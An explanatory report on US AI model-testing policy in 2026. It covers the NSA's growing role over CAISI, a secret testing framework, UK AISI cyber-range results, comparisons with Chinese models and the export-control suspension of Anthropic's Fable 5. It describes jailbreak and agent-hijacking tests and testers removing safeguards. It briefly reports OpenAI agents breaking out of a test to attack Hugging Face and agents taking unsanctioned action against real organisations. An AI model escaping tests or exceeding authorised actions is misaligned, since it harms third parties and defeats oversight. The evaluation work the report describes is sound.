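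Intelligence agencies gained only partial control of testing. President Biden had already given the NSA the classified cyber tests in 2024, and the order leaves CAISI's work on biological and chemical weapons unchanged. It also does not mention models that act on their own outside human control. The most important change was that the NSA went from running some tests to deciding which models mattered. Some administration officials complained to the Journal that the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

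It is unclear whether all three lead bodies were able to do their jobs. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, noted that the Homeland Security agency had lost one in three of its employees to the administration's cuts, and that the administration had pushed almost every top career official out. Since Trump took office, the Senate had not confirmed anyone to lead the agency. If it is too weak to do its job, the NSA will have even more influence over the tests.

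### The memorandum of 5 June

Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. He addressed it to 15 officials, including the secretaries of state, war, energy and the Treasury and the heads of the CIA and the FBI, but not to the Commerce Secretary.

The memorandum is mostly about adopting AI. Trump wants the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". He gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing rules so that their staff can quickly get new models from several suppliers.

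Trump also gave security agencies several jobs close to CAISI's. The Pentagon, acting through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI for national security. The President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director will review these before publication, "where appropriate". The Director of National Intelligence is to prioritize studying foreign AI, a task Lutnick had given CAISI a year earlier. The NSA's AI Security Center is to partner with willing companies and may run joint exercises with them, attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. Trump also asked for plans for an "AI test range" for national security uses, if Congress provides the money.

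Parts of this are secret. Trump ordered a classified annex within 90 days, and the test methods may themselves be classified.

In one short clause, Trump rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, the October 2024 memorandum in which Biden had made the institute the government's main point of contact for testing private companies' models. No other presidential directive had assigned CAISI that role, but it could still cite Lutnick's June 2025 statement and the White House's AI Action Plan.

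The order and the memorandum give the NSA two jobs. Under the order, its director judges whether a new model is dangerous enough to need special handling. Under the memorandum, the NSA helps other security agencies test and adopt such models as fast as possible. These jobs need not conflict, since an agency that finds a flaw early can have it repaired before soldiers rely on the model. But when a model is excellent at breaking into networks, the director must assess the danger of a capability that the director's own department wants. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, explains that the order itself treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

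### The end of public reports

In the week after the order, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the Journal's article in the Hindustan Times. Asked about it, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called Trump's AI policy "a whole-of-government effort" and praised Cairncross's work. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally and coordinate with other agencies.

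Later events support the anonymous accounts. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press found that CAISI was still not publishing. By then the agencies had finished the framework Trump had asked for. If the halt was meant to last only until officials set up the new system, it should have ended in August.

The halt mattered because CAISI can restrain AI companies only by persuasion. Publishing a report that an American model has a serious weakness puts pressure on its maker and lets other researchers find mistakes in the report. Without publication, the company and the few officials who have read the report decide what to do about the weakness.

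Fall resigned in July after about three months as director (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The director of NIST became acting head of CAISI while still running the rest of NIST. CAISI therefore had no full-time head to defend it when the new arrangements took effect.

### A framework the public cannot read

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August. Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that a White House official called it "complete by the deadline" but would not tell reporters what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework's tests are meant to measure models' offensive cyber capabilities before release, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026).

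The other known details come from people who attended briefings or heard about them. Several told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art", and it leaves out open models. This omission is strange, because testing before release matters most for open models. A developer can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded.

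*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies present accepted the arrangement. The AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. Officials had let the industry suggest changes to a draft, but at the meeting in early August they did not allow anyone to scan or photograph the final text. Companies had to rely largely on memory, sources told Axios for a second article in September, *Scoop* (2026). The same sources said that the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that advanced models cause before release. Such reporting had been a topical issue since July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

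The framework is not classified, but an official told Axios that this did not oblige the White House to "broadcast" it. In Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision not to release it "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that, according to people in the industry, companies that were not at the briefings may decline to take part because they know too little about what they would be joining.

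On 7 August Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the text of the framework, the names of the participants, the terms on which they take part and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. It did not request the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It sued on 1 September, and its *Complaint* (2026) argues that the government has built "a secret de facto regulatory regime" without naming any statute that authorises it.

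The complaint is one side's case in a lawsuit, and it goes further than the order, which doesn't require any developer to submit a model. But ten days after Trump signed the order, a Commerce Department directive based on export controls led Anthropic to suspend two of its models worldwide. Developers who know the government can do this may feel pressure to submit their models, even though doing so is voluntary.

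Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement in September. The National Cyber Director's office later wrote that it would not produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. He put it under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees all the American intelligence agencies. Three other officials lead it with Clayton: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the office that manages the federal workforce. None of the four is from the Commerce Department. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according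 to Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI*.

The Force has 120 days to write a report, so the report is due in February 2027 at the earliest. According to the summary of the Force's reported charter in the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the report will cover the risks of AI, cyber security, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The members will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about break-ins, hacking incidents and attempts to get round their models' safeguards. Such a law would fill part of the gap in the August framework, though it would not require companies to tell the public.

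The charter, as journalists have described it, does not assign the Force to test models itself. The Force could still decide what happens to CAISI, since it will recommend how the government should handle advanced models and CAISI's department has no one in the leadership. Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and Sacks takes part from outside government. Clayton has told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). But he has also cited financial regulators' way of managing risk as a model for AI, so his views on testing are hard to predict.

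### Reporting informally to the White House

The Singaporean broadcaster CNA had reported by 12 October that officials from the testing centre would move to the White House. On 8 November the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, citing two former officials who said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP did not name the office, and the White House did not answer its specific questions.

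CAISI formally remains part of the Commerce Department, but an informal line of reporting can still change much of what it does. A White House official could ask CAISI to test a certain model first, or to hold back a finding until after a product launch, in a conversation that leaves no record. A member of Congress who later wants to know who made the decision would start with the Commerce Secretary, who may not have made it.

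The two former officials are the only known sources for the report, though it fits the events reported since April. White House officials had already removed a director, deleted an announcement and stopped CAISI's publications without changing its place in the government.

### What the security agencies could bring

There is a good case for giving security officials a larger role. The NSA knows about software vulnerabilities that it cannot share with a civilian laboratory, and a test built on real vulnerabilities is a better measure of a model's danger than a public exercise. Publishing such a test would give attackers a list of targets. The British government had made a similar argument when it founded its institute.

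CAISI also has little money, and developers can easily ignore it. Supporters of the move towards the White House told the Associated Press that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Developers may take a warning from the NSA more seriously than one from a small office in a measurement agency. Analysts told the Journal that the June order could disrupt release plans if companies feared that national security officials would find their models risky. A tester that companies fear restrains them more than CAISI ever did, at least in their public releases.

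The money had not arrived by November. It is harder to assess whether the NSA has done what it agreed to do, because its tests are secret. Outsiders cannot know whether it has tested every model released since August, or how well.

### What outsiders fear losing

Critics fear that officials will change or bury findings that embarrass the administration or the companies it favours. No source has shown that anyone has altered a finding. CAISI was also never independent of the government, since a cabinet secretary set its tasks from the start. There is better evidence for a loss of public scrutiny. Researchers could once read and challenge some of CAISI's results, but it has published no new ones for months.

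Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute said that if companies were building harmful capabilities and governments were then using them, "we wouldn't know". Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told the Associated Press that the appointments of Clayton and Michael show that the administration treats model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

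The most detailed proposal is Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. Liu reads the June order as letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. If the NSA makes a mistake, she argues, no outside expert could catch it. She would keep the benchmarks classified and leave the final decision with cleared officials, but the Pentagon would appoint outside assessors from research centres that already do secret work for the government, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, in consultation with the NSA and the Homeland Security agency.

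Liu's plan answers the argument from secrecy well, because these centres have clearances and secure buildings. They also take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. She accepts that another layer of assessment would take time and money. But many of these centres depend on the Pentagon for income, so although they could tell the NSA that its test was badly designed, they might be less willing to say that the military was adopting a model too quickly.

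In a policy blueprint the week of the order, OpenAI called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said that CAISI could do sophisticated tests and had good relationships with the leading companies. He may well be right, but OpenAI also has an interest in keeping testing at CAISI, because CAISI is a familiar civilian tester that cannot stop a release, while security officials might delay its products.

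Sacks's objection applies to both sides, because he distrusts heavy testing by anyone. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fears the new system for similar reasons. He told Semafor that the administration was heading for a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden. Campaigners for smaller government and campaigners for more oversight agree that companies and the public should be able to read the rules.

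### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle some of this by law. Jay Obernolte's bill, which the House science committee advanced in June, would make CAISI permanent. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-sponsors the act, argued that this work "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", Nolan reported.

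Trahan also criticised the Super Intelligence Force for lacking a durable strategy with authority from Congress. Josh Gottheimer, another House Democrat, asked whether it would produce real protections or only good publicity, according to the Hindustan Times.

A law that made CAISI permanent would protect it from abolition by a cabinet secretary, but would not necessarily bring back the public reports. Officials stopped those reports in June 2026 without changing CAISI's legal status, and a later White House could do the same unless Congress also requires the centre to publish.

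## How a national-security test of an AI model works and who can use the result

UK AISI still publishes some of its results, and one example shows how a national-security test works. In April 2026, it tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually skilled at hacking, by having it attack a simulated company network. It was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In May, a newer version succeeded in six of ten.

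### Getting hold of the model

The developer first has to give the testers access to the model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and UK AISI's first results came from testing it before deployment. UK AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the second set of results and warns that a model can improve considerably without getting a new name.

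CAISI has updated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the partnerships "ongoing" under new memoranda. CAISI also said its agreements allow tests in classified environments.

Testers often want a model with its safeguards partly or fully removed. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and they add separate filters that block some requests and answers. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a study of a Chinese model, the testers ran Mythos Preview and two other American models with the filters off but the trained refusals still in place. Such a model may refuse a task it could have done, so its score can be too low. In other tests, developers have given CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards removed.

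A military cyber unit would want much the same version of a model as civilian testers, because a model that refuses to attack networks is of little use to the unit. A developer that has prepared this version for the testers has already done part of the work of supplying the military.

### Bringing out its best performance

The testers then try to get the model's best performance, mainly by giving it good tools and enough computing. They measure the computing in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on the simulated network, 40 times the limit on its shorter standard tasks. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, so its three successes in ten attempts probably understate what it could have done with more tokens.

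Small details of the set-up also affect scores. When CAISI tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt that the developer, Z.ai, recommended. The prompt only specified the format of the answers, but without it the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. CAISI also repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and got the same results, which suggested that it had set the model up properly.

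A hurried tester would be tempted to save time at this stage, and might then miss abilities that the model has.

### The simulated network

UK AISI uses two kinds of cyber task. In the shorter kind, called capture-the-flag, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

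The longer kind takes place on a cyber range, a simulated network with vulnerabilities that experts have planted in it. UK AISI named the range in this example "The Last Ones". It has about 20 machines in four sections, according to a later joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to controlling all of it. The testers record how many steps it completes, so they can tell a model that nearly succeeds from one that fails immediately. In April Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

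The range is easier to attack than most real networks. It has no defenders, it lacks common defensive software, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The designers also made sure that a route to full control existed. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems once someone had given it access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

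A failed attempt can be just as hard to interpret. In April the model did not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site's control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial machinery. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

Tests like these carry some risk themselves. The AI Security Institute has disclosed that during one routine cyber test, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations.

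### Comparison with human experts

Officials can interpret a score better if they know how long a person would need for the same work. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. It has better evidence for its shorter tasks, because it timed experts on more than a third of them. Experts estimated the times for the rest.

From these times, UK AISI calculates the length of task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, this was 16 minutes. In February 2026 the testers estimated that the figure for the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025 they had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

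Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did so well that the method stopped working properly. Only six of the shorter tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. UK AISI could tell that the model was better than the trend predicted, but not by how much. The institute has since been working on harder ranges with active defences.

### Who receives the result

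The developer and the testers' own government learn the result first. UK AISI uses its estimates to help governments prepare. It also works with the NCSC, which advises businesses and is part of GCHQ, so a British intelligence agency routinely learns of these findings. In the United States, CAISI said its agreements help developers improve their products and give the government a clear view of AI capabilities and international competition.

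Defence and intelligence staff do more than read the American results. In November 2024 the US institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members, who came from:

- the Pentagon, including the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI in the armed forces;
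- ten national laboratories and the Department of Energy, which oversees them;
- Homeland Security, with its agency for protecting civilian networks;
- the National Institutes of Health.

By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, with CAISI in the lead. Members design tests and assess risks together, and carry out red-teaming exercises, in which they attack or misuse a system to find its weaknesses. They also share expertise and equipment. For example, a nuclear weapons laboratory can judge whether a model's answer about a warhead is correct.

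NIST included "conventional military capabilities" among the Taskforce's subjects. Its stated aims were to maintain American leadership in AI and stop adversaries from misusing American technology, so it probably meant how a model could help a hostile army. But testers could use the same questions to find out whether the model would help an American army. The announcement sets no limits on how members may use what they learn.

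Classifying a test also changes who can use the result. The developer's engineers may need clearances to read all of it, and most of the officials who already have clearances work in defence, intelligence or nuclear weapons.

### Three uses for one score

UK AISI published the Mythos Preview result with advice for defenders. It urged organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep full logs, and referred them to the NCSC's scheme for basic protection. This advice is useful even if nobody uses Mythos Preview in an attack, because UK AISI expects other developers to build models with similar abilities.

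A minister could use the same score to argue for delaying a release. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because it feared misuse, as The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports. It also started a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*. No public evidence shows that UK AISI's test caused either decision, but the test supported Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable.

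Epoch AI also cites sceptics, who object that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe. They are right about the scores, at least on The Last Ones, where GPT-5.5 also succeeded in three of ten attempts. The lack of a catastrophe is weaker evidence, because the public version of GPT-5.5 has the filters that testers switch off.

A military planner would learn from the score that the model can, without help, do work on a weakly defended network that would take an expert about 20 hours. That might be enough to make him ask for the model. He would not learn whether it could stay hidden in an enemy's network for months, because the test did not penalise it for setting off alarms. UK AISI's planned ranges, with monitoring and defenders who respond, should give a better idea of whether it could. They will make the test more useful both for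 safety and for choosing a model for an attack.

### What ten attempts can prove

Ten attempts is a small number. If a model succeeds in three of them, its true success rate on that task could be well above or below 30 per cent. A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates. For a proportion p of successes in n attempts, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. If p is 0.3 and n is 10, this comes to (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11 to 60 per cent. The table gives the interval for five of the published results on The Last Ones. It leaves out a score of seven of ten, with an interval of 40 to 89 per cent, which UK AISI and CAISI reported without naming the model.

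| Model | Result published | Complete takeovers | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Kimi K3 (Chinese) | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap a good deal, but the versions could still differ in ability, so a direct comparison is better. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives about a 37 per cent chance of a gap at least this large between two equally able versions. The newer version is probably better, since it also completed Cooling Tower, but the rise from three to six is weak evidence by itself. The testers would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80 per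 cent chance of detecting a real improvement from 30 to 60 per cent.

All these attempts were also on one network. A thousand more attempts would give a very precise success rate for The Last Ones, but would not show how well the model performs on a network with a different design.

### Capability and reliability

The institutes' cyber tests are capability tests, which measure what a model can do at its best. A commander needs reliability tests, which measure how often a system does its job correctly under the conditions of use. Military testers normally run these. They need to test the version that troops will receive, with its safeguards and ordinary computing budget, while a simulated enemy interferes.

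The two kinds of test apply very different standards to the same score. Suppose an attacker's model succeeds 30 per cent of the time and he can try ten times without anyone stopping him. His chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. Even if the model succeeds only 11 per cent of the time, the bottom of the interval, his chance is about 69 per cent. For a security official this is a serious threat. But a commander who has one chance to disable an air-defence network before his aircraft arrive could not rely on a tool that fails seven times in ten.

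Showing that a system is reliable takes far more testing. If a system fails at a rate f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, a tester needs 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which takes at least 299 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the tester needs 473 runs in total. At the same confidence level, ten runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 26 per cent, and 100 show that it is below about 3 per cent.

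War leaves less time for testing. Suppose a headquarters wants an AI system that sorts reports of enemy movements, and its testers have time for only 30 realistic trials. Even if the system gets all 30 right, its failure rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent. At that rate, a headquarters that used it 200 times a day would get about 19 wrong answers a day.

Testers can run many copies of a software test at once, so money can partly make up for lost time. They can't do the same with exercises that need soldiers, jammed radios and tired operators. If a model is updated, 299 successful runs with the old version do not prove that the new one is as reliable. Developers may update their models every few weeks in a war, and testers would have to decide each time how much testing to repeat.

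Time pressure would therefore harm the institutes' tests less than the military's. A single success shows that a model can do something dangerous, and testers may see one within hours. In a crisis, officials might quickly have impressive evidence of what a model can do but hardly any evidence of how often it goes wrong. They might then treat evidence of capability as if it were evidence of reliability.

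CAISI's tests for agent hijacking come closer to what a commander needs. In this kind of attack, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent abandons its user's task and does something harmful. An army that lets agents read captured documents would want to know how often this succeeds, but CAISI measures it in a simulated office with email, calendars and documents.

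### Tests of Chinese models

CAISI can test Chinese AI models without the developers' permission, because Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers, so its questions never reached a Chinese company. The White House had asked for such assessments in its AI Action Plan, and CAISI published its first in September 2025.

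| Published | Chinese model | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | The best US model solved over 20% more cyber and software tasks |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the best US models |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar overall to a US model six months older, and in cyber to one four months older |
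| July 2026, with UK AISI | Kimi K3 | Reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against 28.5 for the best US models |

In the 2025 study, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tasks. The largest differences were in security. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, that DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

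Later Chinese models did better in some of these areas. CAISI found that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2. But the model never refused when the testers asked it to develop attacks on software, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent such work either.

The estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from a method that psychologists devised for exams. CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results. On the scale it publishes, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about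 93 per cent of the time. CAISI then looked for an American model with about the same ability as DeepSeek's and found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model had been only about two months behind. CAISI's figure is more believable because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included two sets that were not public, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained its model on the answers. However, outside researchers cannot check the scores on those two sets. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is even less certain because it is based on a single set of 41 tasks.

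Critics have good reason to watch how officials present this work. When Lutnick announced the 2025 study, he claimed that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". He had also given CAISI the job of securing American dominance of AI standards. One headline finding was that an American model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. The American model was GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's flagship, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

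The record since then suggests that CAISI's staff report what they find. In May 2026 CAISI published the less welcome result that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven sets of tasks. It also reported that GLM-5.2 had better security than other Chinese models.

The safeguard comparisons in the GLM-5.2 report exaggerate the difference between the models themselves, because CAISI tested the American models with their outside filters on and the Chinese ones without any added filters. They are still a fair comparison of what customers get when they use an American service or run a Chinese model themselves. On biology, CAISI measured how readily and in how much detail the models answered sensitive questions, but not whether the answers were correct.

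Members of Congress value the reports. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, credits the centre with a leading role in showing the public how Chinese models compare with American ones. In August 2026 Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to Lutnick that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. White House officials had ordered a halt to public reports in June, but the assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both came out in July, so the officials seem to have made an exception for tests of a rival's models.

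Other testers have since disagreed about how far behind China is. The Straits Times reported that NIST estimated GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August 2026, was about four months behind leading American systems in cyber. Anthropic found a much smaller gap in one test, in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts and Mythos in 14 per cent. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different tasks.

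These estimates have a large gap for a war planner, because CAISI can test the models that Chinese companies release, but not any that they keep back or build for the Chinese armed forces. Its GLM-5.2 report also contains no search for backdoors, although Lutnick had asked the centre to look for them. If a war began, Beijing could tell its companies to stop publishing weights. CAISI could still test the models it had already downloaded, but its assessment of Chinese AI would be out of date within months.

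## Who has the legal authority to stop or compel the release of a model

Neither institute can give orders to developers, but other parts of both governments have some power to stop or compel a release. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market, though lawyers still dispute whether the department had the authority to do so.

### What the agreements give the institutes

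The American agreements are known mainly from announcements, in which CAISI and the developers describe joint research and access to models before and after release. None of the announcements mentions a right to delay or forbid a release, or a penalty for a developer that withdraws. Britain's published memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, both from 2025, are not legally binding.

A developer that left would therefore break no law. The institute would lose early access to models and access to versions with weakened safeguards, and would have to test the public version as any customer could. It could not test a model that the company kept for its own use.

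Developers have kept cooperating voluntarily partly because they fear stricter measures. In May 2026 Axios reported that the leading companies saw cooperation as a way to avoid "more draconian steps". In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily, according to S&P Global (2026). A developer that stopped cooperating might therefore be punished, though not by CAISI.

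### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cyber work. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

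The complaint came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on a call with White House officials, who encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). According to Axios, at least five other companies also called senior officials.

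Some officials were already worried about who had access to an earlier Mythos model. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use it, and Anthropic had then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable was released.

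The two sides disagree about what happened on 12 June. An administration official told Axios that officials had talked to Anthropic for hours early that day, trying to persuade it to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not explain the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline worldwide.

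Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, wherever that person was, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick had not ordered a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off. A developer that could check might have kept serving Americans. Such an order also leaves American soldiers and officials free to use the model.

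### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two provisions, set out in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick imposed the licence requirement in an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that takes effect immediately.

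It is doubtful whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States has exported it to that person's country. But a Fable user sends text and gets text back, without seeing the model's weights or code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

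The department could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though an expert can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

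Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the government's case at least plausible. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he points out that the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. A model's answer might contain such information, for example instructions for a cyberattack, and that could justify controls on dangerous answers. To ban all foreign access, the government would also have to show that Fable's safeguards could not keep those answers from users.

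He also notes that in January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under export law. The House presumably thought existing law did not cover it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never have to decide whether they were lawful.

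The process was also in dispute. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice steps that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters do not need one. That may be true of such letters in general, but it does not settle what the act requires for emerging technologies.

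### What CAISI contributed

The same four members asked which technical evaluations lay behind the order and who had prepared them. Kessler told the House committee that the department had acted on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was CAISI's function. It is unclear whether CAISI had studied Amazon's method before the letter went out. If CAISI started when Amazon alerted the White House, it had about a day to study the method.

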